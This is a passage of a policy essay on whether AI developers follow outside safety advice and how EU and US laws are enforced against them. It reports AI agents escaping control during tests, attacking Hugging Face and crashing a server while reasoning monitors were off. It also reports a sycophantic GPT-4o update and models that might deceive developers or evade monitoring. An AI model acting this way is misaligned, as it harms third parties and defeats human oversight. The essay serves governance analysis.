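On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. A week later, OpenAI said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because automated tests and trials with users looked good. It had begun withdrawing the update three days after the release, and it later admitted that launching had been the wrong call.

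The testers had expressed unease but had not recommended against release, and the danger was nothing like that of a methane explosion. But the case shows how a company can discount a warning without anyone formally refusing it. The testers had only an impression to set against the measurements that supported the people who wanted to launch. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

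OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 provides a rare count of accepted and declined advice. Anyone can download and modify these models, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had tested for misuse, including METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. OpenAI reported that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. According to its publications list, METR released details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October.

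Half is a lower share than the two-thirds of CSB recommendations that recipients carried out, but 22 recommendations are too few for a firm comparison. They also concerned how OpenAI tested the models and reported the results, so declining one didn't necessarily leave a danger in place.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey the report relied on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounted for later changes and reached the same verdict. The report's conclusion may still be true, but Anthropic could publish the report and keep working whatever METR thought of it.

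In the Hugging Face incident, part of the failure lay in the recommendation itself. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Giving the responders power to order a halt would have made no difference that day, because they saw no need for one. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. OpenAI acknowledged that monitors meant to read the agents' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

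### What the outside investigators could recommend

After the incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives little basis for judging whether OpenAI follows outside advice on repairs. Its scope excluded the investigation process, the planned remediation and, according to a shorter post by Greenblatt (2026), the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

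Their agreement limited what the researchers could study, roughly as if Istanbul had invited the experts to study how the methane exploded but not whether the tip needed drains. The limit had some justification, since OpenAI was still investigating and six days is a short time. The company also invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, partly to help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. The public can't tell which suggestions OpenAI rejected unless it publishes all of them. Even adopting every security fix might not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

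Outsiders have tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents at least once since then. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on three weeks of stress-testing it. They found several new weaknesses, which suggests that the repair was incomplete, but the testing also suggests that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders look for faults.

Developers may sometimes be right to reject a tester's advice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. An engineer can measure methane in a rubbish tip, but a model may misbehave in an artificial test and behave well in use, or the reverse. This uncertainty is a reason for a careful developer to ask for more evidence, though a careless one can use it as an excuse to go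 ahead.

### What outsiders don't see

Counting these cases would not reliably show how often developers follow safety advice, because outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish. Suppose developers receive 100 recommendations, follow 60 and refuse 40. If they publish half of those they followed and a tenth of those they refused, the public sees 30 followed and 4 refused. Developers would appear to follow 88% of recommendations when they actually follow 60%.

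Public evidence can also be biased toward refusals, because journalists and dismissed employees have more reason to report a refusal than a routine fix, and a disaster may expose a warning that would otherwise have stayed private. This bias and the opposite one may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is. The board committee's two requests for delay became public only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI.

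Outside evaluators often need the company's permission to publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

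Wijk and colleagues also admitted that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They wrote that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions. The EPA's Region 5 had a similar worry about Michigan, but the EPA had a legal right to keep supervising the state.

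Coverage is also uneven. METR's publications list for January to early November 2026 contains six reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic, two devoted to OpenAI and none devoted to Google. Google was, however, one of four developers that gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A company that invites more reviews will accumulate more published criticism, so the developer with the fewest documented faults may be the one outsiders have examined least.

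### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and its wording allows auditors to have much less access than an employee.

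Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture could lose a valuable partner by publishing an unwelcome finding, though it may well do careful work.

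METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more independent. Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic employees may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories set in advance.

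But six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compared them with the resident teams that examine large banks. He expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were good choices but the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

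| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company trains, builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays, and the two are business partners |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Six people; redaction in set categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
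| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This works a little like a duty to reply, because Apollo can make a refusal public. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

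Employees may be afraid to talk to the evaluators. By October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to outside assessment. The dispute is hard to judge without the evidence behind the dismissals. A developer has secrets to protect, but if staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably say less than the rules allow.

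The reported terms of these agreements cover access and publication, and none lets an evaluator delay a release. Embedding evaluators should therefore help most with finding dangers and making refusals public, and only indirectly with getting a recommendation accepted.

### How a developer differs from a city council

An AI developer can act much faster than Istanbul's councils could. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop its largest training run, whereas Ümraniye had to go to court and the councils needed somewhere else to send the lorries.

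But a developer makes money from the activity it would have to stop. The deterrence condition from the Chinese mines applies here with one term missing. If nobody can fine a company for rejecting internal advice, going ahead pays whenever

$$rL < c,$$

where *r* is the chance of an accident, *L* the company's own loss if one happens, and *c* the cost of waiting. Suppose a delay costs $500 million, and the model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company releases the model. If the accident would also do $90 billion of damage to other people, the total expected loss is $1 billion, and waiting would have been the better choice for everyone together.

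OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are a legal safeguard against that reasoning. When its directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stronger than most companies accept, but it is hard to enforce because OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety decision.

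Developers can also change the rules they have trouble following. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the policy changes divided safety experts. Even with these conditions, the policy allows weaker safeguards when competition is most intense.

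Istanbul's councils, by contrast, could not rewrite the national waste regulations they were breaking. A law that binds a developer to its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. The US Supreme Court predicted much the same effect on government agencies' plans in *Norton*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the older framework, OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available, while under the new one it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach, so its practice may not have changed.

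The developer also controls the evidence. The experts at Ümraniye could inspect the tip without the city's help. According to METR's proposals, as reported by The Decoder, a thorough investigation of an AI incident would require running the models involved, reading complete records of what they did, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The company controls access to all of these, and in the Hugging Face investigation it also chose which dates the outsiders would examine.

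## Which laws bind AI developers, and how they have been enforced

AI developers control most of the evidence about their own models, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand some of it. The United States has no comparable federal law. A few states have passed their own, all with much smaller fines than the EU's, and President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

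### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control, large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

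The Commission works through its AI Office, and a case against a provider can go through these steps:

1. A scientific panel alerts the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU (Article 90).
2. The Commission requests documents and information from the provider (Article 91).
3. The AI Office evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
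4. The Commission requests a remedy. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
5. The Commission fines a provider that broke its duties, withheld information or access, or ignored a requested remedy. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It can only advise, and Article 90 doesn't oblige the Commission to act on its alerts. The Commission can also act without an alert, and it has opened its own channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

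A Commission "request" under Article 93 is in practice an order, because a provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can also take every step from the first question to the penalty without a national government's consent, which makes this chain much shorter than the one at Ümraniye.

It is less clear how far these powers apply before a model goes on sale. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover the attack. However, the company signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories agree to manage systemic risks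 during development as well as after release.

National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems. EU countries had to designate these authorities by August 2025, but several missed the deadline. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that member states still have to make sure the authorities have enough resources. A country without a working authority may fail to punish a local firm for a deceptive chatbot, but the Commission can still investigate a frontier developer.

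### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, in two sets. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

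The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could lead a company to think, wrongly, that it may ignore them. For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a provider may lawfully ignore a simple request, although the Office can fine it for a misleading reply. For models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer as well as for answering incorrectly.

In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow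 its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine against a model provider. Four months is a short time for an investigation. The EU took more than four and a half years to fine Meta over its advertising, and a hasty fine could fail in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had called for early enforcement, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

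The Commission also has to consider how the United States will react. When it announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay a very big price. Meta has refused to sign the code of practice, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the Act, but not signing removes one convenient way to show that they are complying.

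### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, a weaker law. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models.

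California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their models before release. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

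Companies must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Fortune, 2026). The statute defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone could fall outside both categories.

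SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework, but it doesn't let an official block a release, order a safeguard or require the developer to accept an evaluator's advice. The law's strength therefore depends partly on how the developer wrote the framework, an issue that came up within weeks of the law taking effect.

### The Midas Project's allegations

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required OpenAI, under its own Preparedness Framework, to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, which would have broken SB 53.

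*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy in this model. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

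OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification in the safety report released with the model, so the public learned how OpenAI understood the rule only after the company had applied it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for violating the framework itself. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, with no earlier case to guide it.

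The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, should be easier to check. It concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, which divides systemic risk into cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each new model should get a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

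OpenAI again said that it was complying with the law. It had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices met the regulations. That answer is incomplete because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment then depends largely on whether it promised only to assign the tiers or also to publish them. If it promised only to assign them, it may have done so without publishing the results. However, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had committed to publishing its risk assessments.

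In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, it had not announced a penalty against any company under SB 53.

### California turns to older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two long-standing laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that harm or endanger a whole community.

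The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models that it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, while telling the public that it kept tight control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these reports don't all describe cyberattacks.

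The state also claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's complaint. The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. But the two older laws have an advantage for the attorney general, because they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from unsafe practices.

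OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The objection about being singled out has some force, because Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in July. It would matter more if the suit were only about unreliable models, but the suit is largely about what OpenAI told the public and how it supervised its tests.

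The two sides also disagree about how much information OpenAI has provided. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in the autumn, and his office complains that it received mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. A judge can order OpenAI to answer a subpoena and punish it for refusing. METR and the other outside evaluators can't compel answers, so the lawsuit may reveal more about the July attack than the voluntary investigation did.

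Other officials have taken the same route. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under laws including its deceptive trade practices law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that eight states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, and that California's later suit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

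Four days before Bonta's suit, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that no developer has a reliable way to control its models, and cites the companies' warnings as evidence. It quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike the state, private claimants under this law must show that they have lost money or property. A warning about a future disaster won't meet that test, so the organisations will probably have to rely on money they have already spent because of the companies' conduct.

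### New York, Illinois and the move towards audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first breach and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text much closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, generally 72 hours, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

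California added laws on auditing in 2026, and Illinois' SB 315 will require audits from 2028. Audits could close the largest gap in SB 53, which is that outsiders must work out from published documents whether a company kept its promises. Someone with access to internal records could have quickly checked whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk tiers. But an auditor who finds a breach can't make the company fix it, and may hesitate to report it if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

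### Federal investigators and a voluntary accord

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Under its main statute, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. An inquiry could therefore lead to binding rules for one developer, but the first fine might be years away.

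The White House preferred a voluntary accord to binding rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court or fine a company for leaving it.

The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. A company that tells customers it follows the accord but doesn't could face a deception claim from the FTC or a state. California is making that kind of claim about OpenAI's safety promises. Specific promises carry the most legal risk because vague ones are easier to defend. If a signatory promises "internal controls" without describing them, a court has little to compare with the company's conduct.

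### Washington against the states

In American AI policy, some states want stricter rules and the federal government is resisting, whereas at Ümraniye the local authorities failed to apply strict national rules. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but the president can't override a state law by himself. He needs Congress, a federal agency acting within powers Congress gave it, or a court.

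Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on them from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws his administration considered burdensome.

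The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had meanwhile suggested that it might use its authority to override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) reports that California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected. They seem to have a good legal case, because Congress gave the FCC power over communications, and a rule about testing models for dangerous capabilities has little to do with phone lines or broadcasting. Since *Loper Bright*, courts also no longer have to defer to the FCC's reading of its own powers.

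Companies can challenge state laws in court without federal help. In December 2025 xAI sued California over another law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

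The main argument for overriding state laws is that a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The administration also argues that the burden could slow American companies in competing with China. These are good reasons for one national law but weaker reasons for removing SB 53 now, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and New York adopted much of the same text.

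The states' best reply is that Congress has not passed anything to replace their laws. Overriding those laws before replacing them would leave inspectors with no safety rules to enforce against developers. One compromise would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, like the one OSHA used to put pressure on Arizona. That would protect people in lax states, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want.

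Not all the companies want weaker laws. In August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI wanted rules to go beyond reporting. A demanding law can favor large developers, which can afford compliance departments more easily than new competitors can, but OpenAI's proposal may also be sincere.

States may also be too lenient with companies they depend on. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Chinese counties that depended on coal revenue often protected their mines. California still sued OpenAI, which suggests that the state's financial interest hasn't made the company immune, but we can't tell from one lawsuit how many others the state decided not to bring.

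Reuters reported in November that members of Congress were debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Democrats had just won both chambers. According to voter surveys described by Uuk, concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. The new Congress may be less willing to override the states, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass a national law.

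### How much a fine costs a large developer

Consider a firm with a yearly turnover of $20 billion. It takes in about $38,000 a minute, so the maximum penalties look like this:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the firm needs to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover: $600 million | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, later breach | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| SB 53, or a first breach of the RAISE Act | $1 million | 26 minutes |
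| Florida's law on deceptive practices | $10,000 per violation | 16 seconds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |

The last three amounts apply to each violation, so the total depends as much on the number of violations as on the amount for each. If a court counted every missing risk tier in the second Midas allegation separately, three releases with four categories each would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million, or a little over five hours' revenue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, 80 incidents and two defendants would produce only $400,000. But if the court counted one violation for each of a million customers who read a misleading promise, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations, so a company can't easily predict what it might owe.

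Under the deterrence condition from the Chinese mines, a fine deters a firm only if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose complying would delay a release and cost the firm $50 million. A single $1 million fine could not deter the firm even if it were certain to be fined. The maximum European fine would, if the firm thought its chance of paying it was more than about 8%. If the delay cost $500 million, that chance would have to exceed 83%, and no company is likely to think it that high when the regulator has never issued such a fine.

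A market restriction could cost the firm more than any fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and the Commission made it withdraw all its models there, it would lose $4 billion a year. The order would also cut off European businesses that had done nothing wrong, much as withholding Michigan's water grant would have hurt towns other than Flint. The threat would be believable only if the Commission were willing to harm those businesses. Restricting one model would be easier to justify and would still cost the firm more than most fines.

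### New laws and unused laws

A law without any enforcement may be too new for anyone to have used it, or officials may have had the chance and not taken it. The record in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Law or commitment | Since when | What an official can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Demand information, test models, order changes or withdrawal, impose fines | Two rounds of questions |
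| SB 53 | January 2026 | Ask a court for a fine | No announced penalty; two public allegations against OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Demand reports and seek fines | Not yet in effect |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Require outside audits | Too early |
| General consumer and nuisance law | Long before modern AI | Subpoena records, seek court orders and penalties | Suits by California, Florida and other states |
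| White House accord | September 2026 | Nothing in court | Voluntary |

The European Commission's powers are somewhere in between. The Commission has begun to use them, but it has probably not had enough time since August to investigate a frontier developer fairly. If it is still only sending questions at the end of 2027, the delay will be harder to excuse.

SB 53 is the only AI safety statute here that officials have had almost a year to use. The Midas Project made a specific public allegation against OpenAI within six weeks of the law taking effect. But the absence of a penalty doesn't prove that officials ignored a breach. The attorney general may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, or he may be saving the claim for the case he has already filed. His office doesn't have to publish a decision not to sue, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it rejected the Midas Project's argument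 or never examined it.

The law has also had effects without a penalty. OpenAI wrote its May framework partly to comply with California's law, and the Midas Project could identify the missing tiers only because that document existed. Publishing a framework is easy, however, and nobody yet knows whether a possible $1 million fine would make a developer delay a model that was too dangerous to release under its own framework.

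## Does the state's duty to protect life cover private AI development?

Legislatures chose to pass the laws that California and the European Commission are using against AI developers. Human rights law limits that choice, because a state can violate the right to life by failing to regulate a dangerous business or to enforce its existing rules. No court seems to have applied this duty to frontier AI development yet, and the closest cases concern rubbish, mudslides, a flood and an armed schoolteacher.

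The defendant in such a case is always a state, so nobody can sue OpenAI in the European Court of Human Rights. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that companies have no direct duties under international human rights law. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles aren't binding. A ruling would therefore affect a developer only if the state responded by passing a law or enforcing one.

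### A duty to regulate and a duty to step in

The right to life gives a state two duties to prevent deaths, the broader of which is to have a working system of safety rules. In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to any life-threatening activity, "whether public or not" (paragraph 71), and above all to industries that are dangerous by nature. The words "public or not" matter for AI because most frontier developers are private, whereas the case concerned a public rubbish tip in Istanbul. Under paragraph 90, the rules must cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and must make those involved take practical precautions. The state must also have a procedure for finding faults.

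The narrower duty is to act against a particular danger. The European Court of Human Rights defined it in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about its worries, and somebody repeatedly vandalised the family's home. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and his father Ali, who died. Under the *Osman* test, a state violates the right to life if:

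1. the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person or people; and
2. they failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it.

The Court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard could breach the duty. The Osmans still lost, because none of the vandalism had threatened anyone's life, a psychiatrist had found no mental illness, and the police reasonably thought they lacked the evidence to arrest Paget-Lewis. The Court also said that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and governments have relied on that phrase ever since.

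Turkey argued in *Öneryıldız* that nobody had shown the danger from the tip to be immediate. The Court answered in paragraph 100 that the risk of an explosion existed long before the experts described it and could only have grown while the dumping went on. A risk that is already present can therefore count as "immediate", even if nobody dies from it for another two years. This reading helps people who want AI regulated, though they would still have to show that the danger is present now.

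The state's third duty is to investigate when people have died. If officials fully understood a danger and ignored it, failing to prosecute them may be a separate violation. One of the Court's reasons for requiring an investigation, in paragraph 93, was that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to explain such an accident. In an AI accident, the developer would have that knowledge. A state that could see only the records a company chose to release would struggle to meet this duty, so it probably needs a legal power to demand the rest.

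### Mudslides, a flood and toxic waste

In *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities had done too little to protect people from mudslides in Tyrnauz, a Russian town in the Caucasus, even allowing for their broad discretion. The town regularly has mudslides in summer. One damaged its protective dam in 1999, and that August the official monitoring institute told the regional government that the dam needed repair. Mudslides in July 2000 killed several people, including Ms Budayeva's husband. Russia called the disaster an act of God. The Court also said that states deserve more leeway over the weather than over man-made dangers. AI is man-made, so a government could expect less leeway over it than Russia had.

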